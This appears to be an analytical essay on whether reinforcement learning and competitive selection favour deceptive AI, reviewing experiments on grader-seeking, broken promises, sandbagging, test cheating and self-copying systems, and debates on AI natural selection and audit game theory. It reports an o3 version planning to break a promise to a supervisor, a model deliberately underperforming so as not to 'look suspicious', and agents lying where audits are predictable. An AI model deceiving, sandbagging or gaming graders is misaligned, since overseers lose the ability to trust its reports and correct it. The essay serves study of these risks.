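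An auditor that always reports a fault is never wrong if every model it examines has one, but it is wrong half the time if half of them have none. Rosu and Wang found they had to include models without planted faults to keep false alarms rare. They also replaced individual scores with comparisons between two investigations of the same model. Once the grader could recognise honest reporting, the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6 out of 100, and its audits scored higher for quality than those of a much stronger model, 72.7 against 68.0.

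### Whether the model represents the truth

A trained model can make a false statement without representing it as false. In a study by El and Zou, a model's sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The model may have filled the gap with a likely guess. A social media post from the same study gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the news article in the model's input gave it as at least 78. The model had the correct figure, but the post alone doesn't show whether the change was a lie or a copying error.

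Stronger evidence comes from chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its work. One version planned in its chain of thought to make the promise and then use the tool anyway, and added, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It then did both, and didn't tell the user that it had broken the promise.

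The model made its plan before the promise, so it had represented what it was going to do when it promised the opposite. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it shows that such deception is possible but not how common it is. In other runs, the model might have made the promise with no plan to break it and changed course later, and a count of broken promises includes both cases.

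A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record. On tests designed to bring out reasoning about graders, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so at least some of those actions were taken without mentioning it in writing.

Researchers can look for unwritten reasoning in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is good evidence that the representation affects what the model does. However, these measurements concern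 only the grader and do not show whether a model represents its own statement as false.

### Whether misleading people serves a goal

Højmark and colleagues also describe a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Ofria's organisms also performed below their ability and escaped a penalty, but they did so because selection had removed the alternatives. The Mythos model's stated reason concerned what an observer would conclude. If that reason guided its behaviour, the model was misleading people in pursuit of a goal.

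A model's stated reasons can be wrong, so a better test is to change what it believes about the consequences of its behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues did this by training copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learnt from them that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while the company's leadership wants honesty. Another learnt the reverse. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

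The researchers avoided putting these claims in the prompt because a model may take them for a test. When they gave GPT-5.5 a direct choice between the grader's preference and the users', it recognised the test and wrote the code users would want. They also found that describing only one party's wishes wasn't enough, because models assumed the others agreed.

They first measured preferences that have nothing to do with honesty, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Let *R*₁ be the share of runs with a given behaviour when the model believes the grader wants it and the other party does not, and *R*₂ the share when these preferences are reversed. The influence of the grader is then

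$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model favours the grader. To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, each to please a different party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). The measure mostly identified the right party, although the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

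Over four stages of its training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leadership and European law across 14 sets of coding tasks. Its preferences among those three changed much less, so reinforcement learning had made it more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authorities in general.

The same method also showed a large effect on broken promises. The late version broke its promise in 87 per cent of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for the early version were 40 and 24 per cent. By the formula above, the grader's influence rose from 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one. This means that believing the grader rewarded finishing the task, rather than honesty, roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and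 multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one.

The late version was also the more honest of the two when it believed honesty was to its advantage, keeping its promise in 91 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent for the other. Training had made its honesty more conditional, rather than making it lie more in general. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

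These results are the best evidence here that a model can mislead people because it expects a reward. They don't show whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The documents may also have had unintended effects. Both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. The documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task left the late version's promise-breaking close to its original level, so the large gap came mainly from the other set.

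Not every model responds this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by the online writer vigji (2026), reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also found large differences between models that had learnt to cheat on tests. On one coding preference, such training increased the grader's average effect from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another. The amount and kind of training probably matter a good deal.

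### Why the habit of pleasing graders might spread

Teun van der Weij and colleagues study why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures on a trait. They verified it on different models and training pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to suggest that one such pressure is variety in training, with more varied training making a model more likely to become reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and acting on it.

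A hypothetical example shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose a model can earn full reward on each task either with a trick that works only on that task or by working out what the grader rewards. At first, each trick is 1,000 times as likely as reasoning about the grader. Each round of training on a task doubles the weight of both methods, and the gain for reasoning about the grader carries over to every other task. After 20 rounds on one task, both weights have doubled 20 times, so the trick is still 1,000 times as likely. After two rounds on each of ten tasks, each trick's weight has only quadrupled, while the weight of reasoning about the grader has grown about a millionfold, making it roughly 260 times as likely as any one trick.

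Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, no matter how unlikely it is at the start. Real training may not follow this pattern, because a general method can be harder to carry out or less reliable than a simple trick.

Attention to the grader spreads in these models, but it leads to deception only if the grader rewards false or misleading outputs. An honest policy can also work in many settings. If graders reliably detect falsehood, an honest policy and one that attends to the grader will usually behave alike during training, so telling them apart takes an experiment like that of Højmark and colleagues.

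### Cheating, and whether training can stop it

Some evaluations of AI agents count cases of cheating, which does not always involve deception. An agent that finds the answers to a test and reports using them has cheated without misleading anyone.

Such counts also depend on the detector. NIST, the US government's standards institute, used a tool to search records of earlier evaluations for agents that had obtained information they weren't supposed to have. People reviewed every case NIST reported, but it cautions that the tool may have missed others and that the counts are not absolute claims about any model. A model that hides its cheating well would look better in such a count than one that cheats openly.

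Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists common forms of cheating, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program and downplaying problems. It describes this misbehaviour as still "somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles the pursuit of high scores. This description also fits the experiments. A model may try to satisfy the grader in one kind of task and ignore it in another, so one deceptive transcript is weak evidence that the model pursues the same goal everywhere.

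Developers can also select against deception. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve the model's scores on safety tests. The best methods significantly reduced the misbehaviour and largely preserved the model's abilities. They also outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours.

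A model could learn to pass the tests without becoming more honest, as Ofria's organisms did. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by checking the trained models on a test that the agents had not used and in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour. The improvements persisted in both, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, so it is unlikely that the models had merely learnt the answers to particular questions. The results are weaker evidence against the possibility that a model can recognise a test of honesty in any form. It would be more informative to change the trained model's beliefs about the grader and see whether it stays honest.

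## Whether selection could favour deceptive AI

In the experiments with digital organisms and language models, researchers could usually identify the rule that rewarded deception and change it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that the problem is much wider because AI development itself meets the conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble the older ones they build on, and some spread more than others. Competition between companies and between countries could then favour AIs that deceive people, even if nobody sets out to build them.

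Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their AIs not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. An AI given the second instruction may rarely break the law, but it can do so whenever that would be profitable and it is unlikely to be caught. The companies using it therefore do better, and others copy them.

As applied to deception, the argument depends on four claims:

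1. Deception evolves where the interests of sender and receiver partly conflict and signals are costly to check.
2. Training AI models, and choosing which ones to keep, copy and buy, are forms of selection.
3. This selection rewards what the evaluator believes to be good, including convincing falsehoods.
4. Better detection makes deception rarer but leaves some of it worthwhile.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich are the main critics of Hendrycks's argument. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people decide which individuals breed. They mainly dispute that selection will make AIs selfish and power-seeking. An AI could be deceptive without being either, so even if they are right, selection may still favour deception.

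### Whether a model has anything to gain

The animal cases support the claim about conflict and checking. Begging chicks want food that their parents would sometimes do better to keep, and an intruder can test a mantis shrimp's threat only by risking a blow. It is less obvious what an AI model would gain by deceiving anyone.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that AI has nothing to gain from deceiving people. The genes for a moth's wing pattern become more common if the pattern fools birds, even though the moth knows nothing about it. But the future of a language model in use doesn't depend on whether it fools the person it is talking to. Boudry thinks that models only appear to deceive. They learnt from the writing of people, who sometimes lie, so they produce lies where a story calls for them, as they produce declarations of love in a romance.

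That is a good reason to distrust anecdotes about models that lie in contrived stories. But during training, a model's outputs affect its later behaviour, because false reports that earn high scores become more common. The misleading effect helps to explain why the behaviour exists, which is all that Artiga and Paternotte's definition of deception requires. Imitation alone also doesn't explain the o3 experiments well, because reinforcement learning made the model's promise-breaking depend much more on what it believed its grader wanted.

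Some tasks are much harder to check than others. A computer can quickly check a formal proof, but to check an agent's claim that it read 200 documents carefully, someone may have to read them too. If selection works in training as it does in biology, training should produce more false reports about work that is hard to check.

### Breeding and natural selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of the term. He uses the minimal definition to show that AIs undergo natural selection, then bases his predictions on what blind selection has produced in the wild.

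Dog breeding meets the minimal conditions too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing those that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. Selection produced the opposite of selfishness because people controlled reproduction. People also control how new AI systems are produced. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could breed AIs to be as lethal as possible.

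Hendrycks anticipated this objection. In an appendix, he argues that people's choices are themselves a product of competition, because companies select whatever keeps them ahead of their rivals. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer as competitive industries. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

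These examples show that competition does not necessarily make a technology more dangerous. They are less reassuring about deception, because customers and regulators can select only against failures they notice. An airline cannot hide a crash, but a false report does not damage anyone's reputation if nobody detects it.

Other critics think people have less control over AI reproduction than the comparison with dogs suggests. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their objection that many people can cheaply copy and modify models with public parameters. Even if the original developer selects for docility, online platforms may select for engagement or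 the ability to evade filters.

Boudry replies that thousands of independent farmers bred the crops of medieval Europe, and nobody calls that blind selection. In his view, if an AI becomes addictive because a company wants attention, the harm comes from human motives. This may be right, but it doesn't address the argument about deception. A company that keeps whichever model best holds its users' attention will spread false claims if those hold attention better, possibly without knowing it.

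### Adjusting one model instead of sorting many

Most training repeatedly adjusts one model rather than selecting from a population of models. In gradient descent, the usual method, a computer works out how a small change to each of the model's numerical parameters would affect its score. It then adjusts them all slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

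This makes it less likely that training will produce an instinct for survival, but it can still favour a behaviour much as selection would. Suppose a model lies with probability *x*, and lying earns Δ more reward than honesty on average. If liars and honest individuals were types in a population, the replicator equation would be

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \Delta\,x(1-x).$$

For a toy model with one adjustable parameter for each of the two behaviours, gradient-based reinforcement learning gives

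$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2\Delta\,x^2(1-x)^2.$$

In both equations, lying increases whenever it earns more than honesty. The equations differ most when lying is rare. When its frequency is 1 per cent, lying increases at 4 per cent of its maximum speed in the population but only 0.16 per cent in the trained model. Neither process can favour lying if it never occurs. But real models use the same parameters for many tasks, so training on one task can make lying more or less common in another.

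Boudry argues that deception would count as Darwinian only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations. This requirement is reasonable for competition between products, because companies have released few generations of models. It matters less within training, where a model can go through thousands of adjustments before release.

### What evaluators reward

Hendrycks points out that people who try to reward an AI for telling the truth end up rewarding it for saying what they believe is true. If the AI knows more than they do, it may get more reward by confirming their mistakes. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, since graders have only their own judgment to go on. How much it matters depends on how often that judgment is wrong.

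The same problem can affect buyers. Suppose a company tries two models on 100 tasks. One model completes 70 and admits failing the other 30. The other completes only 64 but reports success on all 100. If the company detects half of the 36 false reports, the second model seems to have completed 82 tasks, and the company buys the worse model. The company would choose the honest model if it subtracted more than two-thirds of a task for each false report it detected. Developers can change a scoring rule like this as soon as they discover the problem, whereas animals have to wait for selection or learning to change how they respond.

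*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that people select AIs for usefulness, which makes them sycophantic instead of selfish. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that AIs will evolve to dominate people, but it supports the argument about deception. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, and if training has rewarded it for doing so even when that is false, its flattery is functional deception. The paper also warns that such models may reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs.

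Hendrycks also describes how an AI might recognise a test, hide its selfish aims until it has passed, and act on them after release. Boudry and Friederich object that this is close to circular, because an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had some. They are right that one would still have to show how selection produced those aims. But an AI can give false answers in a test without having any such aims. Ofria's digital organisms stopped replicating during his tests simply because those that replicated quickly did not survive testing.

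The dispute is partly about whether evaluators can select against traits they do not understand. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behaviour, and that this makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry replies that breeders domesticated dogs without knowing any genetics. But dogs live with people all day, so people would soon notice a dog that was gentle only when its breeder was watching. An AI may do much of its work unobserved, and if it can recognise a test, its behaviour during the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

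Müller and colleagues also object that people have bred animals mostly for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, which might. Boudry points to chess programs, which have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program does not report on its own work, and anyone can see whether it has won, so the comparison is weak evidence about systems whose work is hard to check.

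Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, observed that people can select only for "external and visible characters". Predators are limited in a similar way, since a bird cannot look inside a hoverfly to see whether it has a sting. AI developers have an advantage here because researchers can partly examine what happens inside a model, as Anthropic did when it found a representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5.

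Hendrycks recommends such inspection but doubts that it would be enough. An AI could report its beliefs honestly and still mislead people if it wrongly believed that a dangerous plan was safe. Developers who train a model until the inspection finds nothing wrong may also reward any change that makes deception harder to detect. Inspection is more informative if developers keep some of its results out of training.

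### An audit as an illustration

Societies have punished deception for thousands of generations without eliminating it. Hendrycks's explanation is that people often behave well when they might be caught and selfishly when they think they won't be. He also cites Maynard Smith's work on stable populations that include some deceivers. Whether deception should also be expected to persist in AI depends on how the people checking it respond when deception becomes rare.

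In an example with invented numbers, an AI agent reports on its own work and an auditor checks some of the reports. The agent gets 0 for an honest report, gains 1 for a false report that the auditor misses, and loses 9 for one that the auditor catches. An audit always reveals whether a report is false. The auditor loses 2 on each audit, and each catch saves 40.

If the auditor checks a share *a* of reports, chosen at random, a false report earns the agent an average of

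$$(1-a)\times 1 - a \times 9 = 1 - 10a.$$

Lying is therefore worthwhile only while the auditor checks fewer than 10 per cent of reports. If a share *f* of reports are false, the auditor gains an average of 40*f* − 2 per audit, so auditing is worthwhile only while more than 5 per cent are false. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 10 per cent of reports and 5 per cent are false. As in the game between chick and parent, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs.

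A harsher penalty therefore reduces auditing rather than lying. If the agent loses 19 when the auditor catches a false report, auditing 5 per cent of reports is enough to make lying and honesty equally good. The auditor still gains by checking more whenever over 5 per cent of reports are false, so the rate of lying doesn't change. Slightly more lies go undetected because fewer reports are audited.

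| | Reports audited | Reports that are false | False reports missed, per 10,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 10% | 5% | 450 |
| Loss when caught rises from 9 to 19 | 5% | 5% | 475 |
| Cost of an audit falls from 2 to 1 | 10% | 2.5% | 225 |
| Audits detect only half of false reports | 20% | 10% | 900 |

Cheaper and more accurate audits reduce lying, but they cannot eliminate it in this equilibrium, because an auditor who expected every report to be true would save money by not checking any. To this extent, the example supports the claim that some deception remains worthwhile even when detection improves.

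### What commitment changes

The auditor could instead commit to checking 11 per cent of reports, however few lies it finds. With the original payoffs, a false report would then lose the agent 0.1 on average, so an agent that responds to these payoffs would have no reason to lie.

Commitment also cuts the auditor's total cost for 10,000 reports from 20,000 to 2,200. In equilibrium, the auditor spends 2,000 on 1,000 audits and loses another 18,000 to 450 missed lies. Under the commitment, it spends 2,200 on 1,100 audits and loses nothing to lies. A harsher penalty becomes useful too. If the agent loses 19 when caught, the auditor can prevent lying by committing to check just over 5 per cent of reports.

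The auditor has to keep checking even after the agent becomes honest and the audits find nothing. It could save 2 each time it skipped an audit, but if it did this regularly, lying would benefit the agent again.

A predator cannot make such a commitment. A bird that kept attacking banded insects to discourage mimicry would be stung, while every other bird in the wood would share any benefit. The benefit would also come only after the hoverflies had evolved, probably long after the bird had died. Selection would therefore favour birds that attacked only when attacking benefited them. An auditor, however, can foresee how its checks will affect future reports and bind itself through a contract, a law or a computer program that selects reports at random.

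Commitment works only if audits detect enough of the false reports they check. If they detect half, the auditor has to check more than 20 per cent of reports. If they detect fewer than a tenth, the agent does better by lying even when the auditor checks every report. The agent must also be unable to predict which reports the auditor will check. If it can, it may be honest in those and lie in the other 89 per cent.

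The penalty also has to affect the agent's behaviour. Boudry points out that a model in use has no stake in its future. Catching such a model in a lie will therefore not change it by itself. Either the developer has to use the result in training, or the risk of detection has to affect what the model reports.

Hendrycks suggests that a commitment could fail because people check AI outputs carefully at first, but remove the checks to save time and money after months or years without needing to correct anything. A company that kept its checks would have costs that its rivals avoided. This is a good argument for having a regulator set a minimum auditing rate for all companies, as aviation authorities set safety rules for every airline.

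Developers can also discourage lying by raising the reward for honesty. Suppose the agent lies to cover up failures, and admitting a failure now earns it 0.5 instead of 0. A false report is then worthwhile only if the auditor checks fewer than 5 per cent of reports. But if admitting failure earned as much as success, the agent would have no reason to do the work.

### From an equilibrium to millions of copies

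The audit example predicts how lying should respond to changes in payoffs, not that 5 per cent of AI reports will be false. This prediction assumes that auditors check less when they find few lies and that agents adjust to the rate of checking. Even if both are true, the rates of lying and checking could cycle around the equilibrium instead of settling there, as happens in models of begging.

Biologists who model deception usually assume a population of many individuals that vary, whereas a company may run millions of copies of one AI model. When the company releases a new version, a tendency to deceive can go from absent to widespread in a day. Deceivers may never be rare for long enough for receivers to gradually become more sceptical, so the biological models give little reason to expect honest and deceptive AIs to coexist in stable proportions. Training could remove lying almost entirely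 if audits were frequent and reliable, or make it the norm in tasks where nobody could detect it.

Copying also makes rare failures more important. Suppose a model gives one false report in 10,000. A developer that checks 1,000 reports before release has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no false ones. If the copies then write a million reports a day, about 100 will be false. On the other hand, a single discovery can reveal a fault in every copy. Unlike a bird that has learned to recognise one hoverfly, the developer can then retrain the model and replace all the copies.

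Equilibrium models also do not predict what goals an AI will have. The same rate of false reports could come from a model that is hiding a plan or from one that has learnt which phrases please graders. A separate argument is that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reasons to preserve itself and gain power. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument aside because it does not depend on natural selection, and the biology of deception does little to settle it.

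The biological models would apply more directly to AIs that copied themselves without human control and competed for computing power. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such AIs would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this isn't yet evolution but think it could lead to uncontrolled evolution.

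In such a population, nobody could set the rewards, and attempts to remove the AIs would favour those best at avoiding detection. Müller and colleagues compare this to the way antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts the comparison and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. If some escaped anyway, he would expect a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently.

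*Evolvable AI* recommends that human control over the reproduction of AI systems be centralised and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) reply that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system's ability to evolve is great enough to require such control. They propose assessing the software around a model as well as the model itself, since a model that cannot copy itself alone may be able to do so with the tools that people give it.
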